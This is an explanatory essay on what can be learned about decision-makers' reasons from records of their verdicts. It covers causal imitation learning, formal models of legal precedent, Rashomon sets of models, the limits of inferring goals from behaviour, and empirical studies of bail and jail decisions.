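Many approvals lead to others. For example, a purchasing department may approve a trial order and later a full contract with the same supplier. Kumor and colleagues extend the test to such sequences by working backwards. They test the last decision, replace the expert with the learner there, and then test the decision before it in the altered diagram. A decision passes if the ordinary criterion holds, or if the decision no longer affects the outcome once the learner makes the later ones. They prove that imitation is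 possible if and only if every decision in the sequence passes.

The second way of passing allows a later decision to make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a learner can't tell which suppliers deserve a trial order, but a full inspection report arrives before the decision on the contract. If the learner decides on the contract from the report alone, and only the contract matters to the final outcome, its poor choice of trials doesn't affect that outcome. Testing each decision separately would wrongly suggest that imitation was impossible. In a simulated example of this kind, the sequential method had an average error of 0.04%, while using every available feature gave 0.26%.

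A sequence can also look easier to imitate than it is. In another of their examples, the outcome depends on two hidden coin flips, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first action, X₁, copies U₁. The recorded feature Z is U₁ ⊕ U₂, and the expert's second action, X₂, copies Z. The reward is ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂). Each coin enters the reward twice and cancels out, so the expert always earns 1. The learner can copy the second action perfectly, but it can't observe U₁ when it takes the first, so its reward averages 0.5. This example satisfies an older version of the backdoor criterion, designed for estimating the effects of a series of actions, so that version can't be used to test whether imitation is possible.

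### When the test fails but imitation still works

The criterion uses only the diagram, but the frequencies in the record sometimes allow imitation that the diagram alone does not guarantee. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, and the expert succeeds 82% of the time. A learner that always takes one fixed action matches that rate. Working this out requires recorded frequencies for the action, the outcome, and an intermediate result through which the action has all its effect. The match could disappear if those frequencies changed.

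If the record omits the outcome, another recorded result can sometimes stand in for it. Once that result is known, the learner's way of choosing actions must give no further information about the outcome. The learner then looks for a policy that would produce each value of the stand-in as often as the expert did. A purchasing department might use logged security incidents this way, but it would also need to be able to calculate from the record how a new policy would change the number of incidents.

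The hidden consideration may matter only in some circumstances. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driving record that omits the speed limit. In heavy traffic, drivers can't reach the limit, so their speed doesn't depend on it and a learner can imitate them. Likewise, if an approver asked for an unrecorded security check only on orders of £5,000 or more, the record for smaller orders would be complete. The department could let the learner handle those and send the rest to a person.

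Jamshidi and colleagues prove that full imitation requires the criterion to hold in every such context, and that this is also sufficient if nothing else directly determines the variables that define the contexts. The basic criterion needs only one quick test, but the decision becomes NP-hard when contexts are taken into account, which means that no known method is fast on every large diagram. In a simulated example based on a company's pricing, their method combined contexts with a stand-in for the outcome and earned an average reward of 1.358, compared with the expert's 1.367. Two simpler ways of copying the expert earned about 1.19.

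### Who supplies the diagram?

All of this requires someone to know the causal diagram already. Kumor and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that it is unavoidable for any agent that must act on observations with hidden causes. The purchasing example supports their argument. Imitation is unsafe if the approver was checking security and safe if the approver was short of time, but the record looks the same in both cases, so an analyst could not tell from the features and verdicts which diagram to draw.

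To apply the test, an analyst only needs to know whether anything unrecorded both influenced the approver and affects the outcome. The approver's colleagues may know this even if they can't say what decided a particular request. But if they overlook a consideration, the analyst will wrongly conclude that imitation is safe.

Newer work relaxes other assumptions but keeps this one in some form. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates factors that only the expert can see from disturbances that nobody can see. It uses a task's earlier history as an instrument, a source of variation in the learner's inputs that the current disturbance does not affect. The method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks, including robot movement.

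In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tackle tasks that last a thousand steps or more. In one, a simulated ant-like robot must cross a maze in a wind that affects its compass. A learner that relies on the compass picks up a pattern that depends on the wind and steers into walls when the wind changes. Methods that ignored the causal structure almost never reached the goal. Earlier causal methods achieved between 13% and 71% of the expert's performance on the large maze. The new algorithms averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks, partly because they choose their inputs from a short window of recent steps. Using a short window is correct only if influences don't outlast it and the causal structure stays the same over time. The researchers also knew the causal diagram because they added the hidden influences to these environments themselves,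 whereas a department with an old approval log doesn't know the diagram behind its decisions.

### What an unexplained precedent settles

If the record contains the reason but doesn't mark it, the analyst has the right information but doesn't know which part of it led to the approval. Courts face this problem whenever they apply an earlier decision. *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case rather than a rule, and that later courts must treat that decision as correct. John Horty turned this idea into formal models of how past cases constrain new ones, and Horty (2025) covers the subject at book length. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) concisely defines the two main models.

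Both models describe a case as a set of factors, which are relevant facts that each favour one side. In Horty's result model, a past approval requires approval of a new case that is at least as strong. The new case must have every factor that favoured approval in the old case, and it must have no factor against approval that the old case lacked. Writing F for the factors in favour and A for those against, the two conditions are

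F(old) ⊆ F(new) and A(new) ⊆ A(old).

The result model is based on a fortiori reasoning. If a weaker request was good enough, a stronger one must be too. The model does not use any reason the decider gave.

The reason model uses the stated reason R, which consists of some or all of the factors in favour. The past approval shows that R outweighed everything on the other side, so a new case needs only the factors in R:

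R ⊆ F(new) and A(new) ⊆ A(old).

Suppose that a third approver in the purchasing department does decide by the recorded columns. A repeat supplier, a price under £5,000 and a quotation each count in favour of a request, and a rush counts against it. This approver grants a rush request that has all three factors in its favour. With no reason recorded, it could be any one of the three factors, any pair or all three together, which makes seven possibilities. A future rush request can have any combination of the three favourable factors, so there are eight kinds. The number that the approval settles depends on the reason:

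| Reason for the approval | Rush requests that must now be approved | Kinds settled, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat supplier | All from repeat suppliers | 4 |
| Low price | All under £5,000 | 4 |
| Quotation | All with a quotation | 4 |
| Repeat supplier and low price | All with both factors | 2 |
| Repeat supplier and quotation | All with both factors | 2 |
| Low price and quotation | All with both factors | 2 |
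| All three | Only those with all three factors | 1 |

Only a request with all three factors is settled under all seven reasons, and the result model settles only this kind of request. A rush request from a new supplier with a low price and a quotation must be approved if the reason was the low price, the quotation or the two together, but the other four reasons leave it open. An analyst can't turn this into a three-in-seven chance of approval, since nothing suggests that the seven reasons are equally likely.

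The gap widens quickly as the number of factors grows. With ten factors in favour, there are 1,023 possible reasons. An unexplained approval settles one of the 1,024 combinations of those factors, whereas an approval with a single recorded factor as its reason settles 512. A recorded reason that lists more factors settles fewer cases, because fewer combinations include them all, so an approver who writes "everything about this request looked fine" adds almost nothing to the bare verdict.

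A recorded reason can also be treated as an extra case. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) translates both models into statements about classifiers, functions that assign a verdict to every combination of factors. An unexplained approval tells us the classifier's verdict on that case alone. If the approver recorded the quotation as the reason, we can also count a weaker case as approved, namely a rush request with only a quotation in its favour. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of past cases is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all of these statements and obeys the a fortiori rule. Under that rule, an approval never becomes a refusal because a case gained a factor in favour or lost one against. Even without knowing any of the reasons, a developer could impose the same rule on a learner trained on approvals.

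### New factors on the other side

Neither model settles a case that has a new factor favoring the opposite result. Mullins uses the example of an airline that refused to let a passenger board with a pet crocodile. The court found that this was not discrimination because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. A second passenger is then refused boarding with an assistance dog, which is also restrained and also a risk. Under both models, the court may decide for this passenger because the earlier case did not involve an assistance animal.

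The reason model also limits how the court may justify its decision. The court can't decide for the passenger on the ground that the dog was restrained, because the earlier court ranked the risk above that. It has to rely on the dog being an assistance animal. Similarly, an approver who once approved a rush request because it had a quotation could refuse a similar request that was over budget, but would have to give the budget, not the rush, as the reason. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons in this way, rather than making and modifying rules.

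### Objections to factor models

Recorded reasons constrain later decisions only if later deciders respect them, and Mullins shows that courts don't always do so. A court that wants to avoid a precedent sometimes treats a fact that the earlier court did not rely on as necessary to the result. A purchasing manager could do the same by saying that the rush request was approved for its quotation, as recorded, but only because the supplier was familiar. If deciders may do this with any fact in the earlier case, they can expand every recorded reason until it includes all the factors in favour. The reason model then becomes equivalent to the result model, and recording the reason achieves nothing. Some legal theorists would accept a similar conclusion. Arthur Goodhart argued that a precedent's force comes from its material facts and its outcome, and that the court's own wording matters little.

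Mullins replies that such a reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. It changes what the earlier case stands for, so it needs a stronger justification than a real difference between two cases. He accepts the formal result but looks for plausible limits on reinterpretation that would keep the two models distinct in practice. For an approval system, this implies that recorded reasons are more useful if the organisation restricts who can narrow them later.

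Factors are also too crude for considerations that come in degrees, such as price. When Horty extended his models to such quantities, the reason model again became equivalent to the result model, as he recounts in *Modifying the reason model* (2020). Suppose an approver granted a £4,000 request because it had a quotation. Someone who wants to refuse a later £4,001 request that also has a quotation can cite a new fact against it, that its price is above £4,000. Almost any two requests differ slightly in some quantity, so there is nearly always a way to avoid the earlier reason. Horty proposes a modified reason model that stays distinct from the result model even with quantities.

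Real records contain contradictions, which cause more trouble for a fortiori reasoning than for a statistical learner that can average over them. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one case went to the plaintiff and a second, although stronger for the plaintiff, went to the defendant. A third case then has to go to the plaintiff under the first precedent and to the defendant under the second. The models in that paper and in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) include the date of each decision and the court that made it, which can be used to choose between conflicting precedents. An organisation could similarly prefer recent verdicts, or those of senior approvers.

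Dates and seniority would not deal with careless approvals. In the result model, approving a weak case settles more new cases than approving a strong one. If an approver carelessly approves a rush request whose only merit is a familiar supplier, every later rush request from a familiar supplier must be approved unless it has a new factor against it. The 86% of testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would have set precedents of this kind. Analysts therefore need to remove approvals given from habit, if they can identify them, before they reason a fortiori.

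Someone also has to decide which side each factor favours. CATO, a system for reasoning about legal cases, has thirteen factors for each side, which *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes as stereotypical patterns of facts that give a reason to find for one party. Legal experts can draw up such a list for an established area of law, but in an approval record the direction may be unclear, because a rush might count against a request for one approver and in favour of it for another. Some features have no fixed direction. In Bench-Capon's welfare benefit, for example, the effect of distance to the hospital depended on the type of patient. Combining distance and patient type into a single factor would solve the problem, but only for an analyst who already knew how the two interacted.

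Finally, a fortiori reasoning is safe only if the factors include everything that influenced the approver. Suppose the purchasing department's first approver, who went by the security check, granted a rush request from a repeat supplier at a high price with no quotation. A later request from another repeat supplier, with a low price, a quotation and no rush, would look at least as strong in every column. Both models would require approval even if this supplier had never passed the check. In court, the other side could point out the missing check, and the judge could add it as a new factor and decide the case differently without contradicting the precedent. A purchasing officer who knew about the check could do the same, but a learner restricted to the four columns could not.

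## How far do the verdicts alone pin down the reasons?

Even when an analyst has every relevant column, several rules can fit the verdicts equally well, like the two that matched the whole purchasing record once it included the security check. The analyst can collect all the rules that fit and see what they have in common, instead of picking one.

### Every model that fits

Statisticians call this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models that do almost as well as some benchmark:

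R(ε) = {f ∈ F : E L(f, Z) ≤ E L(f_ref, Z) + ε}

F is the class of models considered, such as all small decision trees. L measures error, and E L(f, Z) is the average error of model f on cases Z like those in the record. The benchmark model is f_ref, and ε is how much worse than the benchmark a model may be. The analyst chooses all of these, so the set depends on those choices as well as on the record.

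Suppose F contains every rule that depends only on previous use and the security check. These two yes-or-no columns make four kinds of request, and a rule either approves or refuses each kind, so F contains 16 rules. If the benchmark is a perfect rule and the analyst tolerates two errors in 100 (ε = 0.02), four of the 16 rules remain.

To compare the rules, the analyst can measure what Fisher and colleagues call model reliance. The analyst replaces each request's value in one column with the value from another request drawn at random, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how much the error rises. Fisher and colleagues usually divide the new error by the old one, but they also allow taking the difference. The table uses the difference because two of these rules make no errors, so the ratio would require dividing by zero.

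| Approve if the supplier... | Errors per 100 | Extra errors with previous use scrambled | Extra errors with the check scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| has passed the check | 0 | 0 | 47.1 |
| has passed the check or is familiar | 0 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| has passed the check and is familiar | 2 | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| is familiar | 2 | 45.6 | 0 |

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. It runs from 0 to 45.6 for previous use and from 0 to 47.1 for the check. The record therefore fits an approver who ignores the check almost as well as one who considers only the check. The two columns have a correlation of 0.96, so a model can use either in place of the other with little loss of fit.

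If the analyst accepts only rules that make no errors, the first two remain, and both rely on the check. But this conclusion depends on the two new suppliers that the approver accepted. If the approver had refused one of them by mistake, all four rules would each have made exactly one error.

The separate ranges also don't show that no rule in the table scores zero on both columns. Because both ranges start at zero, they might suggest that the approver used neither column. The method in *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together.

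Dropping a column and retraining can mislead too. Without the previous-use column, the best rule still makes no errors, and without the check column, it makes only two, so an analyst might conclude that neither column matters much. Fisher and colleagues point out that this procedure compares two different models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the column.

### How many cases would separate two features?

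More cases help only if the two features sometimes differ. Suppose an approver gives each request a score Y, which equals a feature X₁ plus random noise. The record also contains X₂, which has a correlation of ρ with X₁ but no influence on the approver. The noise and both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that predicts βX₁ + (1 − β)X₂ then has an average squared error of

e = 1 + 2(1 − β)²(1 − ρ).

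From Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models, its reliance on X₁, this time as a ratio, is

MR = 1 + 2β[1 − (1 − β)ρ] / e.

A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on X₁ at all. With ρ = 0.99, the results are:

| Model | Average squared error | Reliance on X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only X₁ (β = 1) | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| Weights both equally (β = ½) | 1.005 | 1.50 |
| Uses only X₂ (β = 0) | 1.020 | 1.00 |

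A model that ignores the approver's reason has just 2% more error than one that uses only that reason. The analyst would need about 800 cases for the expected difference between the two models to reach twice its standard error. The analyst would need about 8,000 if the features had a correlation of 0.999, and no number of cases would be enough if they always matched.

### A high minimum does not prove a reason

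Model class reliance is most informative when the range is narrow. If the lowest value is high, every good model relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest value is low, none does. Fisher and colleagues used the method on COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could see the tool's scores but not its formula, much as an analyst can see verdicts but not reasons. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score.

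For this, they had to assume that at least one good model in their class relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did. The equivalent assumption fails when the approver's reason is missing from the record. If the purchasing record leaves out the check and no other column tracks it, every accurate model must rely heavily on previous use. The lowest value in the range for previous use would then be high, even though the approver never considered it.

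The results also depend on which cases happen to be in the record. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that the importance measures then used for Rashomon sets were unstable.

### Telling aims from errors

An analyst with a complete record, showing the verdict on every possible request, could see exactly which considerations change the verdict but still could not tell what the approver was trying to achieve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation cannot infer the person's goals from that knowledge alone.

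They divide the person into two parts. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is.

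Consider an approver who refuses every supplier that has not passed the security check. Several accounts fit:

- The approver wants to prevent breaches and is good at it.
- The approver wants breaches and always chooses the worst way to get them.
- The approver wants nothing and gives verdicts mechanically.
- The approver wants only to give exactly these verdicts, and does so perfectly.

All four accounts predict the same verdict on every request, so not even a contrast case could separate them.

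Preferring the simplest account doesn't single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The last two accounts add very little code to a program for the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The second account reverses both the aim and the planner in the first, so those two are about equally simple.

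Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the mechanical one because it has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment they cite, for example, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. They support this claim with arguments but present it as a conjecture. Even without it, simplicity can't distinguish an aim from its opposite.

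The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If running time counts as well as length, the mechanical account still does well because it takes barely longer to run than the behaviour itself. Requiring the aim and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the mechanical account, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other strange accounts would meet this requirement.

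People often agree about one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, and that behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions. A common assumption is that people usually choose better options over worse ones and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the approver who wants breaches, but it leads analysts to mistake errors that follow a pattern for preferences. If a tired approver refuses everything after four o'clock, an analyst who assumes random mistakes will conclude that the approver sees some benefit in refusing late requests.

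Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help identify their reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has very strong cards and calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could follow the steps in her reasoning, and knew what each one represented, could tell which she wanted.

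None of this matters to a learner that only has to predict verdicts. The check also passes the counterfactual test under all four accounts. It matters when a firm wants a system to do better than its approvers, for instance by granting the good requests that arrive after four o'clock. The system then has to treat some past verdicts as mistakes, and it can't tell which ones from the verdicts alone.

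### Bail hearings in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied Rashomon sets to bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. Since a legal settlement in 2019, the county has released most people arrested for misdemeanours promptly and without a bail hearing. Six groups still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while on pretrial release. The magistrate hears from a prosecutor and a public defender, then either grants a personal bond, which corresponds to an approval and requires no upfront payment, or sets a secured bond, which requires one.

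The researchers started with 531,921 cases from 2020 to early 2025. Most never went to a hearing of this kind. They also removed duplicates, cases settled on paper, and cases with certain other legal restrictions or missing values. This left 22,361 hearings, and the main analysis covers 21 magistrates. Only 17.5% of the hearings ended in a personal bond.

For each magistrate, a program called TreeFARMS listed every decision tree, up to five questions deep, that scored within 1% of the best one on a measure that penalised errors and complexity. The number of such trees ranged from seven for one magistrate to more than 1,000 for some. For Judge 1, the trees the researchers inspected mostly used similar features. For Judge 17, one good tree used the defendant's age, while another left age out and used a medical condition. An analyst with only the first tree might have reported age as one of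 Judge 17's reasons.

The researchers also ranked features for each magistrate by averaging several measures of importance over 100 resamples of the cases. Age was among the top 15 features for all 21 magistrates, the number of warrants for 19, and whether the defendant was African American for 12. They suggest that such results can uncover potential bias. But an average can't show whether every good model of a magistrate has to use race. If some good models ignore it, the verdicts are also consistent with the magistrate having responded to something correlated with race, and the analyst would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

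### Verdicts that no good tree predicted

About 18% of the verdicts did not match the prediction of any tree in the magistrate's Rashomon set. The share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues read the written notes for 100 of these cases and traced all of them to one of three causes:

- **Errors on the form.** In one case, someone had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond.
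- **Events in other counties.** One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which the magistrate knew but the data did not include.
- **Details of the case.** Two family assaults looked alike in the data, but one was much more violent, and only the other defendant received a personal bond.

For anyone trying to recover reasons, only the form errors are noise, although Manchanda and colleagues apply the term to all of this. The magistrates knew their reasons for the other verdicts and often wrote them down, but the data had no column for them.

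The researchers don't report comparing these notes with the notes for verdicts that the trees did predict. Those notes probably also mention violence and arrests elsewhere. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much such details distinguish the unexplained verdicts. The notes also give stated reasons, which may differ from the actual ones, and the county requires notes only for secured bonds.

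The share of cases decided by reasons missing from the record could be well above 18%. The researchers counted a verdict as explained if at least one good tree predicted it. Because there are only two possible verdicts, one that depended entirely on an unrecorded detail would often match a tree by luck.

### Scoring the trees after removing the misfits

The researchers then removed the unexplained cases and fitted one new tree to each magistrate's remaining verdicts. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree captured at least 85% of those verdicts. The researchers conclude that magistrates generally behave "algorithmically", meaning that small, readable formulas can capture their decisions.

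The removal inflates these scores. If a Rashomon set contained only one tree, removing that tree's errors would leave a record that it fitted perfectly, however poor it had been before. The effect is weaker when the set contains more trees. For Judge 4, the best tree was 66% accurate on all the cases, and the new tree was 92% accurate on those that remained. The new trees were also penalized less for complexity, which would have helped them fit.

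For a magistrate with an average share of unexplained cases, 85% of the remaining verdicts is about 70% of all that magistrate's verdicts. The researchers don't report testing the new trees on cases held back from training, so the trees might do worse on new hearings.

There was a good argument for removing the cases, because a model may wrongly attribute a verdict to a recorded feature when an unrecorded detail decided it, which distorts the estimates of importance. But the removal took out only the verdicts that disagreed with the trees. Where an unrecorded detail led to the same verdict as a tree, the case stayed in and the verdict was attributed to the tree.

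Even a tree that predicted every verdict might not describe the magistrate's reasoning, just as Bench-Capon's networks were accurate without having learned all the conditions for the benefit. In this data, a magistrate who always considers how badly a victim was hurt could look like one who decides by the type of charge.

### Agreement within and between magistrates

To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues took many cases and paired each with two similar ones, one heard by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They judged similarity by the recorded features, giving more weight to important ones such as the offence and the defendant's age. The verdicts agreed in 76% of pairs heard by the same magistrate but in only about 55% of pairs heard by different magistrates, a rate the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

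Because 82.5% of all verdicts were refusals, two unrelated cases drawn from the whole record would get the same verdict about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), not 50%. Against that baseline, 76% agreement shows only modest consistency, and 55% is lower than chance. Magistrates who grant bonds at different rates would agree less often than 71%, so the right baseline depends on the rates of each pair. The gap between 76% and 55% still suggests that it matters who hears the case.

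Other results support the same conclusion, with similar complications. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong on about 6% of that magistrate's own cases and on far more of the cases heard by Judges 1 and 8. The 6% is low partly because the researchers had already removed the cases that all of Judge 16's own trees got wrong. They also report that Judges 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. These two magistrates did not hear the same cases, so the figure compares the verdicts that their trees predict for the same cases.

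Some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. A model that predicted the magistrate from case details reached a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for random guessing, so the magistrates did not receive identical mixes of cases. Even so, an organisation that combines the verdicts of several approvers risks inferring a set of reasons that none of them had. It should fit models to each approver separately if it has enough cases.

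### Inferring aims and rules together

A decision tree describes someone's verdicts without any account of what the person wants. Inverse optimisation adds one. It assumes that the decider was trying to find the best available option and then works out what "best" must have meant. This is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't supply. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, use it to estimate an expert's preferences and rules of thumb at the same time. They model the expert as solving this problem:

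minimise c(u)·x − Σ d_r z_r, summing over the rules r

The variable x stands for the expert's decisions and u for the context, such as the level of demand. The costs c(u), some of them unknown, represent the expert's preferences. Each z_r can be 1 only if the decisions obey rule r, and d_r is the reward the expert attaches to obeying it, so the expert can break a rule when something else matters more. The analyst must know all the hard constraints, such as a factory's capacity, and list the candidate rules in advance.

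The software starts with a guess at the costs and rewards. It looks for decisions that would have been better than the expert's under that guess, then adjusts the guess to make the expert's decisions look as good as possible by comparison. It repeats these steps until it finds no better decisions or reaches a set limit.

Holani and colleagues first tested the method on invented experts whose aims they knew. One expert, who planned how three factories would make 15 products, maximised total return but never made more than five products at any one factory. The analyst's model included three possible aims and a list of possible limits on the number of products. After training on 500 plans, the model gave total return a weight of about 49, compared with 1 for each of the other aims, and found the five-product limit. Its predictions for new plans differed from the planner's own by less than 0.5%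 of the available production time.

They then ran the same test without any rules in the model. All three aims got a weight of 1, so the planner's real aim no longer stood out. The missing rule had made the estimated preferences wrong, as well as the predictions. Similarly, if an analyst studying approvals leaves out a rule against unchecked suppliers, the approver may appear to care about price or urgency in ways they don't.

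In a second invented example, a planner assigned five workers to shifts and respected one worker's wish to avoid late shifts unless demand was high. The analyst knew that some workers might have such a preference, but not which workers had it or when the planner would override it. The estimates followed the right trends, but the predicted schedules differed from the real ones by 5.5% on average.

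Holani and colleagues also used real delivery routes from Amazon, with 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. The drivers tended to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting another, rather than simply taking the shortest route, so the researchers added rules that rewarded finishing a group first. They scored each predicted route by how much it differed from the driver's actual route, with 0 for a perfect match. A model based only on distance scored 0.063. Adding the rules reduced the score to 0.057, as did learning the drivers' preferences between pairs of zones without any rules. Using both reduced it to 0.053.

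The rules also made the predicted routes more like the real ones. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between groups of zones 11% to 18% more often than the drivers did, and with the rules, 2% to 6% less often. These results are good evidence that the drivers' routes follow the zones, but they don't show that the drivers thought in terms of zones, since a company instruction or the layout of the streets could produce the same routes.

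In the two invented examples, the analyst's list of candidate rules included the true one. For the delivery routes, the researchers built their candidates from the structure of Amazon's zone codes. The method can estimate how much each listed rule matters, but it can't find a rule that isn't on the list.

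## Can software propose reasons that nobody wrote down?

Listing candidate rules in advance is hardest when the record includes photographs, emails or long answers, because these contain far more considerations than anyone could list as columns in a table. For example, an approver may have responded to something in the email that came with a purchase request. Software can find patterns in such material that correlate with approval or refusal. Someone still has to turn each pattern into a reason that people can understand, and then find out whether it influenced the approver.

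### Predicting jail from a photograph

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tried this with judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data covered just over 51,000 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to early 2020, and included each defendant's charge, criminal record and mug shot. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants.

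One model predicted the decisions from the charge, criminal record, age and sex. A second, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mug shot, and a third combined the two. The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The combined model scored 0.780 and the photograph model scored 0.625, so the photograph model's improvement over guessing was 44.6% of the combined model's (0.125 out of 0.280). The photograph model explained 3% of the variation in the decisions and the combined model explained 11%, so by this measure the photograph's share was about 27%.

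The face alone therefore accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation, though most of the variation was not predictable. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

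Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network's predictions merely reflected known influences. They checked sex, age, race, skin tone and four traits that psychologists have linked to people's reactions to faces, such as trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything people notice but can't describe. Together, these factors and the guesses explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them weakened the link between those predictions and the judges' decisions by just 11%.

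### Getting from a pattern to a word

The researchers next had to find out what the network had learned. A common tool, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. When they tried one on a network that predicted age, the map highlighted almost the whole face and didn't show how the face would have to change to look older.

They decided to alter faces instead. Changing pixels directly to raise a prediction soon produces an image that no longer looks like a face, so they first trained a generative adversarial network on the mug shots. In this method, one network makes synthetic images and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the first makes convincing faces. The software then altered a synthetic face in small steps to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, keeping it convincing throughout. In one pair, the predicted chance was 13% for one face and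 41% for the other. The faces in a morphed pair should differ mainly in whatever affects the prediction, while two real defendants would also differ in countless irrelevant ways.

Because the researchers might have seen what they expected to see in the pairs, they recruited 54 people online to interpret them. Each participant saw 50 pairs, guessed which face in each pair had the higher risk, and got feedback after every guess. Participants began at little better than chance but were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs. They then described the differences in their own words, and research assistants who didn't know the findings grouped the answers. Nearly 40% of the participants had mentioned how well groomed the person looked.

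The procedure had already worked in an easier test, in which the researchers morphed faces by predicted age. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Another 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, as a check that the network used what participants had named. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted risks. Individual ratings were noisy, and two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, but the photographs used for the main results had about 11 ratings each.

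The researchers then repeated the procedure with grooming held fixed. They trained a new network on pairs of defendants, one jailed and one released, matched on skin tone and how well groomed they looked, so that grooming could no longer help to tell them apart. They morphed faces using the new predictions and showed them to 52 people. This time, about 22% of the comments described how heavy or full the face looked.

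### Did these features influence the judges?

Both features predicted the actual decisions. Judges jailed the least groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter. They jailed the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced quarter.

These gaps are larger than the one for violent offences, but the two features together explain only 0.6% of the variation in the decisions. When the researchers controlled for all the other features and the human guesses, the association with heavy faces barely changed, but the association with grooming fell by half and was significant only at the 10% level. All the named features, old and new, together explain 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest is probably error, but the predictions may also reflect patterns that nobody has named.

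The proposals were at least new. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges make these decisions. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but no aspect of appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The staff guessed who had been jailed about as accurately as the network did, but they seemed to be responding to different things, since their guesses and its predictions together explained about twice as much of the judges' decisions as either did alone.

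A follow-up experiment gave some evidence that a defendant's appearance affects the decision to jail them. Participants imagined that they were judges and saw a defendant's charge and prior arrests next to a mug shot, which the researchers had randomly morphed to change how well groomed or how heavy the face looked. Participants were more likely to jail the defendant if the face looked less groomed or less heavy. Because the morphing was random, differences in the defendants' records can't explain this result.

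But the participants were not judges, and their decisions sent nobody to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing whether the features influenced real judges is beyond the scope of their article. They report that the features don't appear to be just proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty. But judges also hear from police, lawyers and sometimes the defendant's family, and the researchers had no record of what was said. If well-groomed defendants more often had relatives in court to speak for them, a judge who responded only to the relatives would seem to favour good grooming.

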